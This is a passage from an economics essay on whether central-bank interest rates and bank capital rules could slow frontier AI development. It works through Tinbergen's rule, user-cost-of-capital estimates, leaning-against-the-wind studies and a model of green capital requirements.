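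Mundell's test compares tools by their effect on AI relative to their effect on inflation. If another available tool has a larger relative effect on AI than the policy rate does, the central bank should keep the rate for inflation and leave AI to whoever controls the other tool. This holds even if the rate has a large absolute effect on AI. The result also doesn't depend on how a tool's "unit" is defined, since redefining the unit changes both of the tool's effects by the same factor. If the policy rate is the only tool, there is nothing to assign, and the government must again choose a compromise.

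Acocella and colleagues extend Tinbergen's counting to separate authorities that share a target but want different values for it. If one authority has enough independent instruments to reach all of its own targets and another does not, the first gets the value it wants and the other's policy has no effect on the shared target. Suppose a treasury wants compute to keep growing by 100 percent a year and can subsidise data centres. If the central bank raised interest rates and took 4 percentage points off that growth, the treasury could increase the subsidy until growth returned to 100 percent. Every borrower would pay more, and AI would develop as fast as before. A proposal to use a central bank's tools for AI safety therefore has to consider what the rest of the government is trying to do.

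### The principle of targeting

When several tools could reach a goal, economists usually recommend the one that acts most directly on the problem, which they call the principle of targeting. Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, stated it in two parts. If a market is failing, the best remedy is a tax or subsidy aimed at the source of the failure. If a government wants to hold some quantity at a certain level for non-economic reasons, such as national defence, a policy that acts directly on that quantity does the least economic harm. Avinash Dixit later treated pollution taxes as an application of the principle, in which a tax on the pollution itself removes the need to adjust other taxes.

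Bhagwati also ranked the alternatives for a country that wants its factories to produce more of some good. A production subsidy is best because production is the only thing it changes directly. A tariff on imports also raises domestic production, but it is worse because it makes consumers pay more and buy less. A tax or subsidy on consumption does not help, and a substantial one leaves the country worse off than doing nothing. A financial tool for AI safety could belong in any of these three groups. Raising capital requirements on a type of loan that frontier developers never use would belong in the last one.

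Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, compare using tariffs for domestic goals to "acupuncture with a fork", and their formula for the best tariff explains why a better tool makes the fork unnecessary. The same reasoning can be applied to a charge on data-centre loans:

best charge per loan = (harm per unit of risky activity − direct charge already on that activity) × units of activity that the loan adds

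Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each $1 million of lending leads to 2 units of hazardous training, and each unit causes other people $5,000 of expected harm. With no direct charge on hazardous training, the best charge on the loan is $10,000, or 1 percent. If developers already paid $3,000 for each unit of hazardous training, the best charge on the loan would fall to $4,000. If they paid the full $5,000, it would be zero. On this reasoning, a financial tool should be used less as rules aimed at AI cover more of the harm.

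According to Costinot and Werning, the principle is limited to domestic problems, and a country has no direct control over what foreigners do. A government can tax carbon emissions at home, but to influence emissions abroad it may have to use trade policy, which then becomes the targeted tool. A domestic AI licence likewise gives a government no direct control over a developer in another country.

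The other limit, which is closer to the stopgap argument for financial tools, is that the ideal tool may not exist, and then a blunt one can be worth using. Costinot and Werning accept this for tariffs meant to reduce wage inequality, since no government can tax each kind of worker separately. Using evidence on how Chinese imports affected American wages, and assuming that the government already has an income tax, they estimate that such a tariff should be 0.07 percent. Large changes in imports had only modest effects on relative wages, so a tariff would disrupt a great deal of trade for each small gain in equality. The case for the blunt tool was correct in principle but justified almost no use of it. Whether the same is true of interest rates and AI depends on how much safety they would gain for each unit of damage elsewhere.

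Mann and Lanz (2013) describe how Swiss officials and politicians used Tinbergen's rule to reform payments to farmers, aiming for one tool per goal. A 1996 referendum had put a clear set of farming objectives in the constitution, and the reformers designed payments to fit them. The draft then had to pass the federal administration, farming and environmental groups, a parliamentary committee and both chambers of parliament. The reformers had an agreed list of goals and a government already paying the people whose behaviour it wanted to change, advantages that someone designing AI policy may lack.

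### Where the rule stops applying

One tool can help with two goals while both need it moved in the same direction. In the example, this is true for the first 2 percentage points of the rate increase, which bring inflation to its target and also slow compute growth. Tinbergen's rule allows a tool to serve several goals if the full set of policies includes enough independent tools, and sharing tools can be cheaper than having a separate one for each goal.

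Many real goals are ranges rather than exact values. Suppose the government would accept inflation between 1 and 3 percent and wanted compute growth of at most 95 percent. Any rate rise between 2.5 and 4 points would then meet both goals with one tool. Someone who wants to use the policy rate for AI safety could fairly argue that central banks already tolerate small misses on inflation. That argument fails if the safety goal is demanding, because no rate in this example gives compute growth of 60 percent with inflation above zero.

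The algebra also works only if the government can set its tools at any level. If the law capped the AI rule at 2 units, the central bank could still get inflation to 2 percent by raising its rate by 1.6 points, but compute growth would stay at about 77 percent. Once a tool reaches its limit, the government in effect has one tool fewer. Many central banks had this problem after 2008, when they had cut their rates to about zero and could not go much lower.

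Finally, the equations assume that the policymaker knows each tool's effects and that these effects stay the same. Theil listed uncertainty about the data, the model and other people's decisions among the difficulties that Tinbergen had left unsolved. The economist Robert Lucas added a deeper objection in 1976, that people change their behaviour when they understand a policy. If AI companies learned that the central bank would raise its rate whenever compute growth exceeded 60 percent, they could borrow beforehand at a rate fixed for ten years. Each point on the policy rate would then slow their compute growth by less than 2 points. Uncertainty about a tool's effects is usually a reason to use it more cautiously, as William Brainard showed in 1967.

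Acocella and colleagues think Lucas's objection damages Tinbergen's original theory but does not make policy powerless, since companies and households have no reason to cancel out a policy completely. The objection does mean that an effect measured under one policy may not hold under another. The straight-line equations have a similar weakness, because they approximate small changes well but can approximate large ones poorly. Economists have often seen central banks move their rates by a quarter or half a point, but they can learn little from this about what a rise of 20 points would do to AI or to anything else.

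## Estimating what interest rates do to frontier AI

In the worked example, each one-point rise in the policy rate cut compute growth by 2 points, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. A realistic figure depends on how much the policy rate changes the cost of capital, how much that change reduces developers' investment, how much compute they lose as a result, and how much capability that compute would have produced.

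### From the policy rate to the cost of capital

The Fed sets an overnight rate, but companies borrow for years at a time to build data centres. The interest rate on a five-year loan is roughly the average overnight rate that lenders expect over those five years, plus compensation for risk. If the Fed raises its rate by 1 percentage point and lenders expect the rise to last two years, the five-year average goes up by 0.4 points and the ten-year average by 0.2.

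Interest rates also affect a company that pays for chips out of its own profits, because it could have bought government bonds with the money and gives up more by buying chips when bond yields are high. In practice, managers follow this logic loosely. In *Corporate Discount Rates* (2023), Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber collected the returns that companies told investors they require from new projects. These required returns moved with the cost of capital, but much less than one for one.

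The Fed's rate is also only one influence on long-term borrowing costs, and AI investment is another. When the Fed raised its rate in September 2026, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had just reached 5 percent. *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, partly blamed borrowing by the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. These companies compete with the government and other borrowers for the same savings. The investment firm PIMCO thinks people overstate this effect and gives more weight to the conflict in Iran and Warsh's willingness to raise rates. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had warned in January that heavy corporate borrowing would push rates up (Fortune, 2026).

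If AI investment pushes interest rates up, high rates and high AI investment will occur together even if each rate rise discourages some investment. This problem affects most of the 2026 debate about whether AI companies respond to interest rates.

### The user cost of capital

Economists estimate how financing costs affect investment by working out the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of owning a piece of equipment. Dale Jorgenson developed the idea in the 1960s. In its simplest form, without taxes, it is:

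user cost = price × (cost of capital + yearly loss of value)

Owning a $100 chip that loses 20 percent of its value each year costs $20 in lost value, plus the return that lenders and shareholders require on the $100. The table shows what happens if that return rises from 8 to 9 percent. Its numbers, and the delays calculated from them, are illustrations, not measurements.

| For each $100 of investment | Chips | Building |
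|---|---|---|
| Loss of value in a year | $20 | $2.50 |
| Yearly cost at 8 percent | $28 | $10.50 |
| Yearly cost at 9 percent | $29 | $11.50 |
| Increase | 3.6% | 9.5% |

The same extra dollar adds proportionally less to the yearly cost of chips because most of that cost is depreciation. Chips depreciate quickly because better ones keep coming out, so rapid progress in chips makes AI investment less sensitive to interest rates.

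Suppose that demand for chips has a unit elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in yearly cost cuts the amount developers want by 1 percent. Developers would then have 28/29 of the compute they would otherwise have had, or about 3.5 percent less. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by that much in about nine days, so developers would reach any given amount of compute about nine days later.

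An elasticity of 1 is the top of the range that Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard gave in their 2002 review of research on taxes and business investment. Their range of 0.5 to 1 would make the delay between five and nine days. A one-point rise in the policy rate also adds less than a point to the cost of capital. If it adds 0.4 points, as in the five-year loan above, the delay is about four days with an elasticity of 1. On the same assumptions, the quarter-point rise in September delayed frontier compute by one day.

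In the worked example, where compute doubled each year, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the cost of capital would take about 2.8 points off growth in the first year, fairly close to the invented figure of 2. But growth would then return to 100 percent. A higher rate lowers the amount of compute that developers want, and once they have adjusted, compute grows as fast as before from a slightly lower level. To keep growth down, the central bank would have to keep raising the rate.

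The goal stated earlier needed three extra months, which is half a doubling period. To delay compute by that much, the yearly cost of chips would have to rise by 41 percent, and the cost of capital would have to rise from 8 percent to almost 20 percent.

### The Fed and AI borrowers in 2026

At Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, Fed officials disagreed about inflation. One group saw continuing price pressure from AI building, while another expected falling energy prices to calm inflation, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). On 16 September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. It held the rate there on 28 October by a vote of 10 to 2, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

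By October, many officials thought AI demand was straining supply and raising the prices of consumer electronics and similar goods. Several believed the pressure had spread beyond the industries that data-centre building affects directly. Lichtenberg adds that almost all the officials expected further rate rises to be appropriate.

The Fed next meets on 8 and 9 December. *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week* (Saphir, 2026) reported on 4 December that traders expected it to raise rates by another quarter point, to a range of 4 to 4.25 percent. Official figures released the same day showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had forecast a gain of 90,000. In response, traders lowered the number of further rises they expected in 2027 from three to two. The Fed's employment goal was already limiting what it could do about inflation, even without an added goal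 for AI.

The rate will also become slightly harder to adjust. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement, October 28, 2026* (2026), Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will be for strategy, with no vote on the rate, and that he expects two such meetings in 2028.

#### How much AI companies borrow

Roytburg cites figures from two banks. The five largest hyperscalers issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Worldwide AI-related debt reached nearly $236 billion in the first five months of 2026, four times the pace of a year earlier, and Morgan Stanley expected about $570 billion for the whole year. The hyperscalers' capital spending had grown to nearly all the cash their businesses generate.

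These numbers support Hoffman's argument that the AI boom doesn't respond to Fed policy, but they also show that the companies have become more exposed to it. Hyperscalers that could once pay for data centres from profits now need to borrow to build more, so evidence from the years when they hardly borrowed may understate how much they respond to interest rates today.

#### Spreads for strong and weak borrowers

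A borrower's spread is the extra yield it pays over government bonds of similar maturity. The hyperscalers at first paid almost as little as a government. Roytburg attributes to the research firm MSCI the view that their spreads have since widened to normal levels for companies with good credit ratings. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) attribute the wide spreads to the volume of bonds and their time to maturity, and do not include the policy rate among the reasons.

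In *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*, Estrada (2026) reported that Warsh saw widening spreads on some assets as a sign that investors had become more selective. Estrada suggests that lenders may increasingly separate companies with a credible path to earning cash from weaker borrowers that depend on optimistic forecasts, but gives no figures for the gap between the two groups.

In a hypothetical case, a strong borrower's cost of capital rises from 8 to 8.25 percent, while a weak one's rises from 12 to 15 percent because its lenders have also become nervous. The yearly cost of chips goes up by 0.9 percent for the strong company and 9.4 percent for the weak one, which might cancel its project. If the weak company was building for a frontier developer, that developer loses some compute. If it was competing with the strong company, the strong company can buy the chips instead.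 Investors are sorting borrowers by their ability to repay, which isn't necessarily related to how carefully they develop AI.

#### "Interest rates get in the cracks"

At the October press conference, Warsh rejected the idea that AI investors expect such high returns that financing costs hardly matter to them. Warsh said interest rates "get in the cracks" and affect almost everything, directly or indirectly. Paul Donovan of UBS thinks the Fed has little influence over AI demand.

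The two views conflict less than they seem to. A data centre with an expected return of 30 percent goes ahead whether financing costs 8 percent or 9 percent, but one with an expected return of 8.5 percent goes ahead only at the lower rate. Warsh and Donovan are both right if some projects, but only a few, have expected returns that close to the cost of financing. The nine-day estimate is consistent with both views because it is a small effect of the kind Warsh describes.

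Survey evidence favours Donovan on the size of the effect. In *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (2021), Steven Sharpe and Gustavo Suarez studied finance chiefs' answers to a 2012 survey. Most expected lower rates not to change their investment plans, and they were only mildly more responsive to higher rates. Companies that expected fast revenue growth were less sensitive than others. AI companies also expect fast revenue growth, but few businesses in 2012 had borrowed on a scale close to today's.

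Warsh's phrase echoes *Overheating in Credit Markets*, a February 2013 speech by Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor. Stein questioned the view that central banks should use interest rates for inflation and employment and leave financial stability to supervisors. Supervisors can restrain a bank, but the risky lending may then move to a hedge fund or an offshore vehicle outside their authority. All of these lenders face the same market interest rates, so monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks". Stein conceded that monetary policy might not be quite the right tool. He answered the objection that the Fed had too few tools by saying that it could change the mix of bonds it holds as well as interest rates.

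Stein's argument applies to AI most strongly on coverage. A developer may find a lender that no bank supervisor oversees, but it will struggle to find one that ignores market yields. Broad coverage doesn't guarantee a strong effect, though, and raising interest rates to restrain AI would also make mortgages more expensive. Stein was worried about excessive borrowing, which a higher rate discourages directly. A higher rate would affect capability risk only indirectly, because borrowing just helps to pay for the equipment that developers use to build dangerous systems.

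#### The chip shortage

A higher rate may have no effect on total compute while chips are scarce. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported that production of Nvidia's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. In August 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion. Even if sales doubled to about $770 billion a year, a 3.5 percent drop in orders would be $27 billion, which is less than the shortfall. The drop would shorten the queue without changing the number of chips made.

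Interest rates could still affect who gets the chips and, over several years, how many chip factories companies build. Nvidia also uses its own money to help customers such as AI labs buy its products, which makes those customers somewhat less dependent on lenders.

### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert lost compute into lost capability. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the task-length measure described earlier, and assume that it depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E:

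growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent β allows ideas to become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. After a while, algorithms in this model grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then both of the things that lengthen the time horizon depend on compute. Horizons and compute each grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, and together with the model this implies:

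growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

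If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues ran a modest test of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

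Their most important assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without needing more chips. In an appendix, they let human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress as well. If the workforce kept growing while compute growth slowed, horizon growth would slow by less than compute growth did.

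In the model, an interest rate rise that delays compute by nine days eventually delays capability by nine days too. If algorithms improved on their own by a factor of 3.5 a year, as the paper estimates, and developers lost only training compute, the delay would be about five days. The delays of several years come from a large and lasting fall in compute growth, which a single rate rise would not produce.

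METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in early 2026, which makes the assumption of a fixed link to compute harder to accept. Compute alone doesn't easily explain this, since standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. But the capability indices show no matching change in trend, so the finding doesn't refute a model of time horizons.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, five days of progress cancel a 3.6 percent rise in costs. But the estimate covers the cost of using AI to match a score that earlier models had already reached, and the cost of pushing the frontier may fall much more slowly. Some of the savings also come from experiments that need compute. The estimate therefore suggests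 that financial tools can't keep an existing capability out of reach for long, but it is weaker evidence that they can't delay a new one.

### A small rise and a credit collapse

The user cost formula assumes that a developer can borrow as much as it wants at the going rate. In a credit collapse, lenders refuse to lend at any rate they would normally charge, and projects stop even when their expected returns are high. If developers added no compute for twelve months, the frontier would reach every later level of compute a year late, which is forty times the delay caused by the extra percentage point on the cost of capital.

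An investment boom can collapse after a series of small interest rate rises. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent between June 1999 and May 2000, during the internet boom. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and spending on telecoms and computer equipment later fell sharply. Economists still disagree about how much the rate rises contributed, because many internet companies were running out of money anyway.

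An estimate of a rate rise's effect should therefore include the chance that it sets off a collapse. If raising the policy rate by 1 point adds 1 percentage point to the probability of a one-year halt, the expected delay from this alone is 3.65 days, about as much as the four days from higher user costs. But the actual outcome would be either a halt or no halt, and the central bank can't choose which or decide how long a halt would last.

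The Fed would also try to end a halt in AI investment. Slok estimated that this investment accounted for roughly 65 percent of US economic growth over three recent quarters, or somewhat less after subtracting imported equipment. If it stopped, unemployment would probably rise and inflation fall, giving the Fed reason to lower rates under both of its main goals. In 2001 the Fed cut its rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent.

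The chips would also outlast the companies that bought them. In 2002, two Asian companies agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, a bankrupt fibre-optic network that had listed assets of $22 billion. A similar sale of data centres would give the remaining developers cheap compute. A shortage of money could also change how much developers spend on safety, which is a separate question from how fast they advance.

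### Who bears the cost

The table of user costs helps explain why so much of the burden of a higher interest rate falls outside AI. Houses, power lines and wind farms, like data-centre buildings, lose value slowly, so interest makes up most of their yearly cost. On the table's figures, an extra percentage point of interest raises the yearly cost of a long-lived building more than two and a half times as much, in percentage terms, as the yearly cost of chips.

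Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive for households and small businesses, and some people lose their jobs. Donovan also believes that wages are already falling behind prices, in which case higher rates hurt people whose budgets are shrinking. The US government pays more interest as its debts come due, while savers gain. The largest AI companies are among the borrowers best able to afford the increase.

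Warsh has shown no interest in making the public pay for AI safety in this way. When asked in September about recent alarm over AI's risks, he left decisions about those risks to "other parts of the government".

### Svensson's study of rates and financial crises

Central bankers have argued for decades about a similar proposal, called leaning against the wind. In a credit boom, the central bank sets its rate higher than inflation and employment require, to make a financial crisis less likely. This policy is the best-studied case of giving the interest rate a second goal.

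Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its rate from 0.25 percent in mid-2010 to 2 percent a year later, partly because some of its leaders feared household debt. Lars Svensson, then a deputy governor, voted against the increases. Inflation fell well below target, and by 2015 the rate was negative. Svensson later set out the general argument against such increases in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2017).

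Svensson considered raising the interest rate by 1 percentage point for a year. On the Riksbank's estimates, this raises unemployment by about 0.5 percentage points at its peak. It also slows credit growth, which lowers the probability of a crisis by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Svensson assumed that the economy is in a crisis about 6 percent of the time, and that a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment for two years. The lower probability of a crisis therefore reduces expected unemployment by at most 0.2 percent of 5 points, or 0.01 points, compared with the 0.5-point increase from the higher rate.

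That comparison is unfair to leaning, because a severe recession does more than proportional harm. Svensson therefore squared the deviation of unemployment from its normal level, as in Theil's loss function. A simplified calculation with the peak values gives:

- a cost of about 0.24 in normal times, from the extra half point of unemployment (0.94 × 0.5²);
- a cost of about 0.32 because a crisis may come anyway and would find unemployment already half a point higher (0.06 × (5.5² − 5²));
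- a benefit of about 0.05 from the lower probability of a crisis (0.002 × 5²).

Earlier studies had overlooked the cost of entering a crisis with a weaker economy, which Svensson found to be larger than the cost in normal times. He added that if monetary policy doesn't change the amount of debt in the long run, leaning mostly postpones crises. When the interest rate returns to normal, credit growth catches up and a crisis becomes more likely than it would have been without leaning.

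Some replies question whether the benefit is so small. *A Quantitative Case for Leaning Against the Wind* (Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, 2016) models a financial cycle that builds up over many years, and finds that a central bank does better by leaning systematically throughout the cycle than by waiting. *The Trade Offs in Leaning Against the Wind* (François Gourio, Anil Kashyap and Jae Sim, 2018) finds that leaning can be worthwhile if crises cause large and lasting losses of output. Svensson answered that the interest rate's effect on crises would have to be 5 to 40 standard errors larger than the benchmark estimates to reverse the result.

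Historical data partly support each side. *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (2021), by Moritz Schularick, Lucas ter Steege and Felix Ward, found that raising rates in the middle of a boom was more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one. A 2023 study by Schularick, Maximilian Grimm, Òscar Jordà and Alan Taylor found that several years of unusually low rates make a later crisis more likely. It may therefore be sensible to avoid fueling a boom with low rates, but still dangerous to raise rates once the boom is large, as the one in AI investment was by late 2026.

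We can apply Svensson's method to AI, but the result depends on how dangerous we assume AI to be. A 1-point rise in interest rates raises US unemployment by half a percentage point at the peak, or about 850,000 people, and delays the frontier by about four days on the earlier assumptions. If each month of delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, four days lower it by about 0.013 points, avoiding roughly 13,000 expected deaths. Many people would accept a temporary rise in unemployment to prevent that many deaths.

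A defender of the rate can therefore accept every estimate of how weak it is and still recommend it, because the harm is so large. Gourio and colleagues make the same point about severe crises. But the same argument can count equally against the rate. If developers waste the extra time while criminals use current models, each month of delay raises the risk, as in the earlier hazard example, and the same four days lead to more deaths. The delay also has to last until the dangerous systems arrive. Once the rate came back down, chips would cost less to own, developers would want the compute they had gone without, and they could make up the four days.

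## Estimating what bank capital rules do

A higher policy rate raises borrowing costs for home buyers and wind farms as well as data centres. Bank supervisors could avoid much of that side effect by raising the risk weight only on data-centre loans, so the capital requirement looks like the more precise tool. How much it would slow AI depends on how much data-centre funding comes from banks, and on how banks and borrowers respond to the rule.

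### The arithmetic of a higher risk weight

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. A bank with a capital requirement of 10 percent lends $1 billion to a company building data centres. If a supervisor doubles the loan's risk weight from 100 to 200 percent, the shareholders' money, or equity, that the bank needs behind it rises from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose equity costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than debt. The change then costs $8 million a year, and a bank that passes all of it on raises the loan rate by 0.8 points:

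rise in loan rate = capital requirement × rise in risk weight × extra cost of equity = 0.10 × 1.00 × 8 = 0.8

If banks fund a tenth of the builder's spending, its average cost of capital rises by 0.08 percentage points. In the earlier chip example, that raises the yearly cost of $100 of chips from $28 to $28.08. If the elasticity is one and compute doubles every six months, the frontier arrives about 18 hours later.

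The assumed 8 points may be too high, because a bank with more equity is less likely to fail, so its shareholders and lenders should accept somewhat lower returns. Anil Kashyap, Jeremy Stein and Samuel Hanson estimated in 2010 that ten more percentage points of equity behind all of a bank's lending would raise its loan rates by 0.25 to 0.45 points in the long run. Doubling the weight in the example also adds ten points of equity, but only behind one loan.

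Even extreme rules have a limited effect when banks supply a tenth of the money. If the bank had to fund the whole loan with equity, the loan rate would rise by 7.2 percentage points and the average cost of capital by 0.72 percentage points, causing a delay of just under a week. If supervisors banned the loans and nobody replaced the banks' money, developers would have about a tenth less compute, which is a delay of four weeks, compared with the three months required by the goal stated earlier.

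### Who pays for AI data centres

Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that the extra compute hyperscalers need would cost about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, gives the bank's breakdown:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Company cash and other equity | about $1,750 billion | 60% |
| Private credit | about $800 billion | 28% |
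| Corporate debt, such as bonds | about $200 billion | 7% |
| Structured finance | about $150 billion | 5% |

Private credit means loans from investment funds that negotiate directly with the borrower. In structured finance, investors buy securities backed by rents or loan repayments. The breakdown doesn't list banks separately, so the one-tenth share is an assumption. It also doesn't separately list insurers, which typically supply money by buying bonds and structured securities or by investing in private credit funds.

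The projection is already out of date for bonds, because the five largest hyperscalers sold more than half of that four-year amount in the United States in 2025 alone. The private credit figure is uncertain too. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), puts private credit to AI companies at a little over $200 billion, almost 8 percent of all private credit loans. It extrapolates that lending to between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030, well below Morgan Stanley's figure for 2028, although the two sources define AI lending differently.

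Outside lenders finance data center buildings more than the chips inside them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment and the rest is the building and its power supply. Hyperscalers tend to buy the equipment with their own money and finance 70 to 80 percent of the rest with outside debt. If banks provided all of that debt, about $1.95 billion, an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest would cost $15.6 million a year. With the depreciation rates used earlier, this is 0.85 percent of the campus's yearly cost, enough to delay the frontier by about two days.

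A bank's link to the developer whose behaviour matters is also indirect. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and got compute mainly through agreements with hyperscalers. The bank may lend to a property company that rents to a hyperscaler, which sells compute to the developer.

Some companies in this chain will pay extra to borrow if they get something in return. Meta sold 80 percent of its Hyperion data-centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion towards a total cost of about $30 billion. The debt pays 6.58 percent interest, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least a percentage point more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. Meta will cover the difference, more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, through its rent. In return, it keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which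 helps its credit rating and share price. Meta therefore accepted a larger increase in its borrowing costs than a doubled risk weight would have added to a bank loan. But Meta is one of the strongest borrowers in the industry, and the same increase might stop a weaker company's project.

### How a penalty on harmful loans can displace harmless ones

Economists have studied a close relative of this proposal, in which supervisors raise capital requirements on loans to companies with high carbon emissions. Oehmke and Opp (2025), in *Green Capital Requirements*, built a model with two kinds of company, clean and dirty. Banks have a fixed amount of equity, and each loan uses some of it up. Banks rank borrowers by the highest return that a loan could earn on that equity:

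highest return on equity = (project's profit + value of the deposit guarantee) ÷ (loan × capital requirement)

The deposit guarantee has value to the bank because the government repays depositors if the bank fails, so the bank's owners keep the gains from a risky loan but bear only part of the losses. Banks lend to the best-ranked borrowers first and work down the list until their equity runs out. The last loan they make is the marginal loan.

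An invented example applies this to AI, ignoring the deposit guarantee. Banks have $10 billion of equity, and a 10 percent requirement lets them lend $100 billion. Data-centre builders want to borrow $60 billion, and banks can earn up to $3 per $100 on those loans. Other businesses want to borrow $80 billion, and banks can earn up to $1.50 per $100 on those. At first, banks lend the builders the full $60 billion, which leaves $40 billion for other businesses.

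| Risk weight on data-centre loans | Return on equity from them | Data-centre lending | Other lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| 150% | 20% | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| 180% | 17% | $56 billion | none |
| 250% | 12% | $8 billion | $80 billion |

Other loans earn 15 percent on equity throughout. When the risk weight on data-centre loans rises to 150 percent, those loans still earn more than that, so banks keep making them. But they now use up $9 billion of equity, and the remaining $1 billion supports only $10 billion of other lending. The rule has cut lending to other borrowers but not to the companies it was aimed at. Data-centre lending collapses only when the risk weight exceeds 200 percent, because other loans then earn more on equity.

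The results are this stark because the model has only two kinds of borrower and its banks cannot raise more equity. Oehmke and Opp also simulated 10,000 clean and 10,000 dirty companies of varying profitability, with banks able to issue new shares. When the requirement on dirty loans rose from 15 to 20 percent, 1,253 companies lost their funding, including 410 clean ones. That proportion depends on illustrative settings, so it is not a forecast for AI.

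The result undercuts the claim that a risk weight on data centres would spare other borrowers. A supervisor has to know which loans banks would drop first to predict who would lose out. A bank short of equity may well keep a profitable loan on a building leased to a hyperscaler and turn away a small manufacturer.

### When the rule has no effect, or makes banks less safe

If the banks in the example had $70 billion of equity, they could make every loan that borrowers wanted, even with a 100 percent requirement on data centres, because they would need $60 billion for the data centres and $8 billion for the rest. In Oehmke and Opp's model, a 100 percent requirement removes the benefit of the deposit guarantee, but profitable projects remain profitable, so a bank with equity to spare will fund them.

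Capital requirements also fail if borrowers can raise money elsewhere. A company that can sell bonds at a fair price borrows from a bank only to get the discount that the deposit guarantee makes possible. If a higher requirement removes that discount, the company sells bonds instead and carries on. Oehmke and Opp conclude that capital requirements are a poor substitute for a carbon tax in advanced economies, where banks have ample equity and other finance is easy to get. The largest AI companies have better access to other finance than almost any polluter.

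Using capital requirements more forcefully to steer lending can make banks less safe. Suppose data centres earned banks $20 on every $100 lent, instead of $3. Even with a capital requirement of 100 percent, those loans would return 20 percent on equity. Other loans, which earn $1.50 per $100, could beat that only if their own requirement fell below 7.5 percent. To steer banks away from AI, the supervisor would have to let them hold less equity behind ordinary business loans than it considers safe. As banks' equity grows, accepting this risk does less to reduce emissions, and at some point the best policy in the model is to stop targeting emissions and focus on keeping banks safe.

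Oehmke and Opp cite Tinbergen on the basic difficulty of using one instrument to address two problems. They also show that when there is a second instrument, a carbon tax set at the right level, bank supervisors do best to ignore emissions.

### Making a later law credible

In the model, capital requirements do have one indirect use, which may be the best argument for applying them to AI. Banks first lend to high-emission companies, and the government then decides whether to tax carbon. A tax would make some of those loans go bad, and taxpayers would have to rescue depositors, so a government that gives enough weight to near-term losses doesn't impose it. Banks can foresee this, so they have no reason to stop lending, and the more they lend, the more damage a tax would do. If no bank had made such loans, the government would have imposed the tax.

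A 100 percent capital requirement on the harmful loans would break this loop, because the banks' shareholders would absorb every loss on those loans. Banks would then know that the government could introduce the tax without risking a banking crisis.

The same could happen with AI. A legislature might want to limit training compute after banks have lent heavily against data centres built for ever-larger training runs. Fear of bank failures would then be a reason to weaken or delay the limit. That fear would be smaller if banks had funded more of this lending with equity, even if the higher capital requirement had not slowed AI development at all.

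But the requirement protects only banks. Shareholders, pension savers and private credit funds would still lose money and could still lobby against the law, and the end of a building boom would still put people out of work. Oehmke and Opp also find that a supervisor with a strict bank-safety mandate would not impose the requirement, because it would see that the loans were profitable and correctly expect no tax. The mandate has to be slightly wider, so that the supervisor sets requirements as if the law were going to pass.

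### What carries over from carbon to AI

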